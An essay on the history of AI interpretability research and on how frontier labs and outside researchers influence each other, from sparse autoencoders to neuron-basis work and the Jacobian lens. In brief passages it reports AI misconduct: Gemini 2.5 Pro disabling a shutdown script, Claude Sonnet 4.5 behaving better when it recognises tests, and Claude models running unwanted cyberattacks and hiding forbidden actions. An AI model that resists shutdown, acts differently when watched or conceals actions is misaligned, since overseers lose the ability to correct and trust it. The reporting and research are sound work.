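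The genomics groups' work was similar in quality to everyone else's on unimportant proteins, but it deteriorated less as importance rose. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on important proteins, while everyone else spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two patterns to competition, which they estimate lowered the quality of important structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. This assumes that any hidden difficulty affected both groups equally. The genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins, so the assumption may not hold exactly, but I see no obvious reason why it should fail badly enough to produce the whole gap.

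A survey experiment supports the same reading. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how long they would take to complete a project. They randomly told some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The first group said 17 months and the second said 11. The second group also planned 3.4 percent fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. The real difference could be larger, since people may not like to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip such checks.

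Other teams later improved on these structures, and the best available version of each closes about three quarters of the quality gap. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. Using various prices per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The top of that range must be too high, because it attributes every repeated structure to racing, and scientists also return to a protein for other reasons.

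Structural biologists once limited the problem by custom. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. More recently, journals including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to reject a paper merely because a rival's paper has just come out.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

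Hill and Stein extended their survey experiment to other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 replies. Researchers in every field said they would work faster if they had a rival. But the survey didn't cover computer science, and outside structural biology, a project's importance did much less to raise the number of rivals researchers expected. Important projects attract more rivals only when researchers agree in advance on which problems matter. Protein scientists largely agree on this, but AI safety researchers often don't, although a striking result from a frontier lab may produce temporary agreement about what to try next.

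AI safety questions are also less well defined. Two teams that study deception in language models will probably use different tests and different models, so the second can still report something new. Two teams developed the same interpretability method, sparse autoencoders, at about the same time, and their papers still differed. Coming second should therefore hurt a safety team less than it hurts a team working on a protein structure.

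Publication habits probably reduce the penalty further. Four in five of the surveyed biologists said they rarely or never circulate a paper before journal publication, whereas AI safety researchers routinely post preprints. Journal placement accounted for nearly three quarters of the citation gap between proteins, but people can read a preprint even if a journal rejects it for lack of novelty. Preprints also let a team learn about its rival earlier, while it can still change course. Outsiders might therefore behave like the biologists who lost before depositing, and widen or redirect their projects more often than they abandon them.

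Whether haste does lasting harm depends on how easily someone else can improve the work. A rushed protein structure is hard to fix because the next team must start almost from scratch. An outsider may need only a few days to rerun and extend an experiment on a small open-weight model if the code is online. An experiment that required a large training run, or access to a lab's unreleased model, is hard to redo, as a protein structure is. Other researchers also need a reason to improve the work. A second protein structure confirms the first and still earns its authors a fair number of citations, but it is less clear that AI safety researchers get much credit for confirming what a lab has already announced.

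The model's greatest limitation here is that it treats its two scientists as equals. In the appendix, Hill and Stein show that each scientist invests less in starting a project when her rival invests more, so the theory allows scientists to avoid a contested project before it begins and to rush once it is under way. Important problems still end up crowded because the prize is large and each scientist has an even chance of winning it. An outsider with a fraction of a frontier lab's compute has worse odds, and if she expects the lab to finish first however much she hurries, she may do better to choose another problem.

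## Sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024: two teams reach the same method

In the autumn of 2023, two teams published the same method for looking inside a language model, 19 days apart. The first team had five members, none at a frontier lab, and the second had 24, all at Anthropic. Both wrote unusually full accounts of what they did and whom they learned from, so we can check how independent the two discoveries were and how the teams shared the credit.

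### One neuron, several meanings

A neural network contains many units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every piece of text the network processes. The network would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but often it doesn't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

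Anthropic researchers had proposed an explanation in "Toy Models of Superposition" (September 2022). A network may need to track more features (properties of the text, such as being in Korean) than it has neurons. It could do so by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Because there are more directions than neurons, the features partly overlap, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once. This arrangement is called superposition.

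An invented example shows why it can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the neurons' activations are (2, 0). Measuring how far this vector points along each feature's direction gives 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only the correct feature, at the correct strength. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the same procedure gives ½, ½ and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, that is, on few features being active at once.

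### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the example we knew the three directions. With a real network nobody does, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to learn them from recordings of the first network's activity. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

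x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of numbers recorded at one point in the text. Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, so multiplying by M measures how far x points along each of those directions. The vector b shifts the threshold for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, c, is a list of feature strengths. The second line approximates x by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength.

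Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so that the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each x from only a few features, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The rows of M all have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

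The loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers still have to read the passages that activate a feature and judge whether they have anything in common. The sparsity penalty also slightly distorts the reconstruction. A commenter on the Alignment Forum gave the example of a single feature that has to reconstruct the number 2. If the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess, the best guess is 1.5.

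### From a shared problem to two papers

Mathematicians and neuroscientists had used this kind of sparse decomposition since the 1990s, and a few researchers had already tried related methods on language models. "Toy Models" listed it as one of three ways to deal with superposition. According to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic then explored all three, including training models to have no superposition. That approach failed because even neurons that fired almost alone still mixed several meanings.

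Meanwhile, three researchers at the startup Conjecture tested the simplest version of the idea in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022). They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether the method found them, and were slightly surprised that it did. Results on a small language model looked different enough from those on the artificial data that they couldn't tell whether the method had worked there. They posted the unfinished work on 13 December 2022 so that others could start using it, and warned that applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training them.

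They thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on the draft. They also tested an idea from a 2022 paper of his, which found that networks trained to remove noise learn sparse features. So the future members of the two teams were already reading each other's work.

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outsiders had to rebuild it. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication posted in June 2023, included public code and mentioned that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, had also replicated the experiment. Over the summer, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and others posted results from real language models. Sharkey, who had moved to the nonprofit Apollo Research, supervised the project. Cunningham and his coauthors posted their paper on 15 September, and Anthropic posted its own on 4 October.

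A few days later, a member of the outside team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both teams had probably been pleasantly surprised that the other was doing similar work. One reader replied that this was a period of multiple discovery, in which "no one team is critical". That seems right, but this was a fairly weak case of it. The scientists who rediscovered Cavendish's results had never seen his notes, whereas both of these teams got the problem from Anthropic and the first demonstration from Conjecture, and each thanked members of the other for comments on its manuscript.

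Sharkey later guessed that the December 2022 post had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He was estimating his own influence and may have been modest. If his guess is roughly right, Merton's view of discovery fits this case well, and someone would have reached the method by early 2024 even without the post.

### What the two teams did differently

The table below draws mainly on the outside team's comparison post. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the Pile is a large public collection of text. The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. An MLP layer is a block of neurons inside a layer.

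| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models studied | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers), both public | One-layer model built for the study |
| Parameters, leaving out the word tables | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (the outsiders' estimate) |
| Text used to train the model | 300 billion tokens of the Pile | 100 billion tokens of the Pile |
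| Activity decomposed | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP layer |
| Data used to train the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that never activate | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Checks used by both | Reading examples, automated scoring, changing a feature and watching the output | The same |
| Further checks | Links between features in different layers; how many features a given task depends on | Comparison with single neurons; how one feature leads to another as the text continues |

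The outside researchers studied larger models than Anthropic did. Anthropic put its resources into the autoencoder, which it trained on about 800 times as much data, and Bricken and colleagues reported that more data made the features sharper. Cunningham and colleagues could finish a typical training run in under an hour on a single graphics card.

In the automated scoring, one language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. By this measure, the outsiders' features were much easier to interpret than neurons or the output of standard statistical methods in the early layers, but the advantage almost vanished in the last layer. The autoencoder's reconstruction also lost a good deal of information.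 When the outsiders substituted it for the activity in one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Anthropic's paper gave better evidence that the features were not accidents of one training run. The team trained two copies of its model from different random starting points and looked for matching features. The typical feature's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its counterpart in the other copy, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

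The teams studied different models and different parts of them, so each paper was a useful test of the other. Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers contained no independent replication, so this was more independent checking than is usual in the field.

### Who got the credit

Both teams gave credit generously in print. Cunningham and colleagues presented their work as building on Sharkey's post and took the idea of superposition from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues described the outside project as "a parallel investigation by our colleagues". They also credited Sharkey and his coauthors for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one approach among several.

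Specialists have often gotten the order right. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from Goodfire, applied the method to an open-weight model from Meta and cited Sharkey first, then Cunningham, then Anthropic. But in a small example of the Matthew effect, a reviewer on LessWrong got the order wrong and seems to have described the outside work as a reproduction of Anthropic's. After someone who knew the history replied with the dates, the reviewer apologized, corrected the review, and said the earlier post now seemed more impressive.

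Citations would be a better measure than anecdotes. In Hill and Stein's protein races, a little-known team that beat a well-known one received 46 percent of the pair's citations. The equivalent here would be 46 citations of the outside paper for every 54 of Anthropic's. We have no reliable count to compare with that figure, and the way the papers are indexed could easily produce a gap of eight points. The outside paper began as a preprint and then appeared with a different first author at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so an index may count it as two works. Anthropic published its paper on its own website, where an index may miss it. The sequel, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), did not reach arXiv, the main preprint server, until two years after it came out.

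Even a perfect count would not isolate the effect of Anthropic's name. Its paper is far longer than the outsiders', with an appendix of advice on training autoencoders and interactive pages where readers can browse thousands of features. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment, and published a summary of one replication alongside the paper. These were good reasons to cite the paper, whoever had produced it. Azoulay and colleagues needed thousands of matched pairs to find a modest effect of status, whereas this comparison has only one poorly matched pair.

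The outsiders probably gained little from being first. Protein research teams that came second by less than a month lost no citations on average, and the gap between these two teams was under three weeks.

### Scaling up to Claude

Neither 2023 paper showed that the method would work on a model people used. Bricken and colleagues explained why applying it to one would take a lot of computation. To look for 100 times as many features as neurons in a layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder needs one matrix of 10 billion numbers to encode the layer's activity and another to reconstruct it, or 20 billion parameters for a single layer. They concluded that much of interpretability would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", the kind frontier labs were good at.

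In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in that layer's activity. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. Others responded to security flaws in computer code, deception or biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into these last features, since a model can have a feature for deception without deceiving anyone.

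About 65 percent of the largest autoencoder's features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million features in use.

The paper lists Hoagy Cunningham as an author and Anthropic as every author's affiliation. Interpretability was then a very small field, so even a few researchers joining a lab could matter. In April 2024, Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in the kind of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer networks, 17 of them on its own team.

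OpenAI soon trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity and released its code, along with autoencoders for open models. Google DeepMind worked on improved designs and released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. By the end of 2024, all three labs were using a method that outsiders had been the first to test on features they could check.

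### What outsiders could still do

No outsider could repeat the Claude experiment. Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some graphs for safety and competitive reasons. A member of the 2023 outside team still examined the results closely in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). He had to guess the model's dimensions, but most of his objections didn't depend on them.

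He observed that the design was almost the same as the one both teams had used eight months earlier, but much wider. He also objected to naming features after the text that activates them most. By Anthropic's own automated ratings, most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge, and the name fits only when the feature is very active. Shutting down a model whenever its "code error" feature fires would therefore cause a great many false alarms.

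In his last test, which needed no compute, he took 22 safety-related features from the 1-million-feature autoencoder and looked for matches in the largest one. He found 7. The number is rough because he matched short descriptions by eye. But the method found a feature for spotting phishing attacks in one run and apparently not in a bigger one, so researchers can't yet rely on it to produce a complete list of dangerous features.

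Outside researchers could also replicate the work on small models. Neel Nanda did so with an open-source one-layer model, and Anthropic published his replication with its 2023 paper. Most of the core results held up, but more than half of the features were almost never active, and strangely, nearly all of these detected the same thing. Nanda was outside Anthropic, but he did not remain a good example of an independent researcher for long. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Google DeepMind.

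A more damaging test came in January 2025, when *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, scored about as well on the usual measures as those trained on real models. Features that look meaningful may therefore reflect patterns in the text as much as anything the model has learned. An academic group with modest equipment can run this kind of experiment, and it raised doubts about results that the labs had spent far more to produce.

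The field also needed better ways to evaluate autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built SAEBench, which scores them on eight criteria, including practical ones such as making a model forget something. Karvonen, Rager and a third author, David Chanin, were fellows at MATS, a training program for people entering AI safety, but their coauthors included Nanda and another Google DeepMind researcher.

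### Did the lab take the idea or help it along?

One could describe this as a lab absorbing an outside idea. Outsiders showed that the method worked on artificial data, then on real language models. Anthropic published a fuller version within three weeks, applied the method to a model whose internals only Anthropic could access, and employed the first author of the outside paper.

But the idea came partly from Anthropic, which had described the problem and named the family of methods that might solve it. Bricken was also working on sparse features before Conjecture's post came out. The independent team, for its part, relied on outside support. OpenAI gave it free credits for the automated scoring, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power through the nonprofit EleutherAI. Philanthropic grants supported two of its members.

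The more favorable account, in which Anthropic's adoption of the method helped outsiders, fits 2023 better. Outsiders got a strong replication, practical advice and a reason for others to take the method seriously. Between June and September 2023, before Anthropic had published anything on the method, at least eight forum posts about sparse autoencoders linked to Conjecture's report, although several came from Cunningham's own team. These outsiders had taken the question from Anthropic's "Toy Models" but had chosen the method themselves.

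Cunningham's team also kept going after June, when it was public knowledge that Bricken had tried the method at Anthropic. On Merton's account, people already close to a result should hurry. The team did publish three and a half months later, but Sharkey attributes the quick, rough posts that started the work to a policy of sharing early so that others could build on them. He considered it a success that two teams had used the result.

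By 2024, most people wanted to know whether autoencoders worked on the largest models, and only a lab could find out. Outsiders gained trained autoencoders they could never have afforded, but much of their work was now testing, improving or criticizing what the labs released. Because three labs had adopted the method, it also looked like the obvious thing to work on in a field of perhaps 50 full-time positions. Several teams later lost confidence in it, and nobody knows what those researchers would have tried otherwise.

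## Interpretability changes direction, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all using sparse autoencoders. Three months later DeepMind publicly cut back its work on them. If outside researchers take their agenda from the labs, many should then have dropped the method too. But some may have dropped it because they had seen the same disappointing results, and would have done so without DeepMind. The dates help separate these explanations, as does what researchers worked on next, because someone who is only following a lab should move to whatever the lab works on.

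### A simple probe beats the autoencoder

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to use sparse autoencoders for a practical job. They wanted to tell, from the internal activity of the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, which takes the list of activations x at one point in the model and computes

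score = w · x + b

A positive score means "harmful". The weights w and the constant b are learned from labeled examples. The team compared this probe with sparse probes, which use an autoencoder's features in place of x and can give weight to only a few of them. A sparse probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

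The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests that used jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A sparse probe with one feature could not fit the training set. One with about 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of the same type, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The linear probe also got worse when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction of x instead of x, so the autoencoder was probably losing information needed for the task.

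The team tested only one task, and the comparison slightly favored the linear probe because they had used autoencoders to find and remove accidental clues in the data (prompts from one source tended to end in brackets, for example). Removing these clues may have prevented some of the linear probe's mistakes. The team also could not say why the autoencoders did badly. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent for autoencoders to find. Still, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority and guessed that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it.

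### Who doubted first

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also relied on three papers by other groups. Kantamneni and colleagues had found autoencoders disappointing for probing, Farrell and colleagues for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. An academic group had also shown in January that autoencoders score well on models with random parameters. All four groups did this work before DeepMind's announcement, so they could not have been following it.

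Only the steering paper, from Stanford, was fully separate from DeepMind. Farrell's coauthors included Arthur Conmy, and Kantamneni's included Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, all of whom worked on DeepMind's interpretability team. The doubt was therefore shared partly because the same people were involved in several of the studies. Outside researchers also joined the labs' work. By the end of 2025 Joshua Engels, who had led the probing study with Kantamneni, was writing with the DeepMind team, and in 2026 Kantamneni coauthored an Anthropic paper.

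I think DeepMind's report summarized evidence that researchers inside and outside the labs had built up together. It may still have had a large effect. A graduate student with one negative result might reasonably suspect a mistake in her code, and would have found it easier to drop the method once a well-known team had done so. DeepMind also ran its test on an open-weight model and described the test in detail, so outsiders could check its reasons for dropping the method.

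### DeepMind and Anthropic turn to nearer problems

In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it (a proxy task), and try the simplest methods first. They thought that in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper they had learned little about whether autoencoders could do what they hoped, because they had spent the time improving reconstruction scores whose practical meaning was unclear.

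In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a DeepMind model, was solving math problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which is not interpretability in the usual sense, and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

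Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of Anthropic's standard alignment tests, but it was also good at recognizing tests. When an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent.

Nanda and colleagues called on researchers in industry and academia to join them. They pointed out that simple methods suit people outside the labs, who have less compute. But they also wanted a higher standard of justification for work on toy models, very small language models, or models trained to misbehave for an experiment, because the findings might not carry over to frontier systems. This helps outsiders who work with recent open-weight models, but those who study tiny networks in depth will find their work harder to justify. Outsiders also couldn't have done the Sonnet work, because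 Lindsey's team was auditing a closed model before its release.

The DeepMind researchers credited others with making the same points earlier, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. One commenter, who had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. He blamed the field's long attachment to the approach partly on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic. He came close to alleging a Matthew effect, but offered no measurement of it.

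Anthropic gave rather different reasons for a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had moved from decomposing whole networks toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude models had also carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

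An outsider can at least partly check the argument about hidden reasoning on an open-weight model, but would need Anthropic's records and the model involved to investigate an incident inside Anthropic. DeepMind had mostly explained why a method was disappointing, whereas Anthropic's reasons came largely from its needs as a company that runs powerful models. Lindsey had also commented on a draft of DeepMind's December post and explained how his team at Anthropic worked, so the two announcements shouldn't count as fully independent judgments.

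The labs also took different approaches. Two weeks before DeepMind's post, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposed training models with few internal connections so that their workings would be easier to trace. Anthropic continued some of its older program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still assumed that individual neurons mix several meanings, and they studied a one-layer model broken down into learned features.

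### Did outsiders follow?

The most direct test would be to count papers on sparse autoencoders in each quarter before and after March 2025. We have no such count, and it would be hard to interpret. Many papers that came out that summer were under way before DeepMind's report, and a simple count would include papers attacking the method along with papers using it.

Estimates of staff numbers are not much better. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers under "pragmatic interpretability" and describes the category much as DeepMind does. But it also lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the philosopher David Chalmers among the people involved, so it must be using the label loosely. Someone who had been training linear probes for years could have joined this category without changing her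 work, so although the name clearly spread, we can't tell from that how many people changed direction.

DeepMind influenced what people argued about. Nanda presented the plan in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post appeared, and outsiders wrote reviews and rebuttals. One review, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the change but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the problem they cared about. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile. It argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that take less effort because they don't look inside a model, so a field that keeps only the winners will lose work that improves understanding. In the comments on the original post, another critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named a practical benefit of their work in advance.

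The DeepMind team partly agreed. They wrote that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, and that they disagreed among themselves about how much. They expected too many people to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it. The value of this advice depends on how many others take it, because if a large share of a small field does, curiosity-driven work soon becomes neglected.

New researchers may be easier to influence than established ones. MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches a course whose week on interpretability features Anthropic's method for tracing a model's internal steps. The week closes with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be only one safeguard among several. Students therefore hear a real disagreement, but both sides are lab researchers.

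### Back to single neurons

The clearest change of direction outside the labs in this period did not follow the labs' own direction. Interpretability researchers had built autoencoders because they believed that single neurons were too muddled to study. In November 2025 Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, who had worked on the Stanford steering paper, reported with Transluce that this belief was partly mistaken. The full paper followed in January, and the machine learning conference ICML later accepted it.

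Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents" it should prefer "are" to "is". They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for this preference, and tested each candidate by fixing all the other neurons at their average activity. If m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, then

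faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with no neurons active) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons active)

where "active" means free to vary with the input. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the full model's preference is 5, that it falls to 1 when every neuron is fixed, and that it recovers to 4.8 when only the circuit is free. The faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. The test also works in reverse, because fixing the circuit and freeing everything else should remove nearly all of the preference.

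About 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. Researchers had usually measured the output of a whole block of neurons, after the model had added the neurons' contributions together. Measuring each neuron before that point made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They had also used a noisier method to estimate which neurons mattered. The Transluce team used a better method, which it and another group, Jafari and colleagues, had developed independently at about the same time. The team adopted the other group's name for the method, and there seems to have been no dispute over priority.

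The team also repeated an Anthropic case study, in which a model works out the capital of the state that contains a given city, and got similar results with neurons. They rejected Anthropic's use of learned features, arguing that such features approximate the model imperfectly and require extra training. DeepMind had also turned away from sparse autoencoders by then, but toward other problems, and no frontier lab had announced a return to neurons that the Transluce team could have followed.

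The idea became much better known in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. By contrast, Anthropic's raters in 2023 could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in the company's one-layer model.

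According to the essay, much of the apparent muddle arises because neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might think the neuron had unrelated jobs. The essay acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job.

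On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper on a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Another model could use a description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

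Two posts followed on 23 November from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers to work with Anthropic staff for a period. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. These are unrelated by the usual standard, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

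*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revisits the kind of task DeepMind tested in March 2025. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, although they beat keyword search. They also find that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons therefore have the same weakness as autoencoder features on this kind of detection task, but they need no extra training.

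On 28 November inneratom-ai (2026), an account new to LessWrong, posted *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside check of Goodfire's sparsity figures. Those figures all came from one model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left out an expert that is active on every token, and counting it raises the share Goodfire's rule keeps from about 8 percent to 18.

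This finding means that a complete explanation of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each were easy to describe. It does not refute the claim that most neurons have one understandable job, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately.

### Why Goodfire got more attention than Transluce

Transluce published about eleven months before Goodfire. Tigges and colleagues list Arora and Wu among eight earlier works that treated neurons as meaningful units, and inneratom-ai calls Transluce's work foundational. But Goodfire's essay was the one that went viral. Goodfire's two publications prompted *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a 14 November response to the idea that neurons are interpretable.

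The breadth of the essay's claim may explain this better than strength of evidence does. The essay claimed that most of a network is understandable, which is bigger news than a sparse circuit for verb agreement, but its figures were preliminary. Transluce's narrower result had passed a demanding test. A long illustrated essay will also reach people who would never open a conference paper.

Reputation probably helped too. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, and the essay now argues that they misread it. Like Merton's laureates, Cammarata was speaking against self-interest, which gave readers a good reason to listen, so at least some of the attention was deserved. We can't say how much attention the essay would have received if its author had been unknown.

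No frontier lab was involved in this contest. Goodfire and Transluce are both outside the labs, and the essay drew attention before the Anthropic Fellows had posted anything. The inneratom-ai post had a score of 1 and no comments when it was new. Short technical posts by little-known people often get that reception whatever their quality, so it may not show that being unknown hurt this one.

Some of the neuron work had even less to do with a lab's agenda. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down and asked the model who it was. With one neuron pushed up, the model replied that it was a smallpox virus. The paper cites another individual's experiments as its inspiration, although it used an Anthropic model to sort the replies.

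### The Jacobian lens

Outside researchers followed Anthropic quickly when it published a cheap new tool. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to say at a given point in its processing. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might answer "Austin" without ever writing "Texas". A good lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers.

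To build the lens, a researcher measures how a small change in one layer's activity changes the activity of the final layer. These effects form a matrix, called a Jacobian, and averaging it over many positions in many texts gives a typical matrix J for that layer. The lens then computes

word scores = W J h

where h is the layer's activity at the point of interest and W is the model's own table for turning final activity into word scores. The highest scores show which words the activity usually pushes the model toward.

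Anthropic had demonstrated this on its own closed models. Within weeks, Elie was studying open models to learn when this structure forms during training, how it changes with model size and whether it transfers between models (*J-space, open models*). Elie was not an expert in the area and would not have had time for the project alone. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, suggested some of the experiments and ran them almost by itself. In September, Makwana ran the lens backward on a laptop, starting from words and looking for a direction that would steer the model toward them (*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, 2026). The method worked for simple behavior such as writing in capitals but was unreliable for anything complex.

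These projects followed Anthropic's lead, taking the question, the method and the name from its work. That work was also much easier to follow up than the earlier work on Claude's autoencoders. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia had published ready-made lenses for open models, and Makwana needed no special access or large computer. If an AI agent can do most of a follow-up study, even mildly curious outsiders may try one, and many will probably start from whichever paper is getting the most attention that month.

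Anthropic's J-lens descends from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong in 2020. By late November 2026, the logit lens had enough variants that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) presented a family tree of them and pointed readers to a benchmark and a guide for choosing between them.

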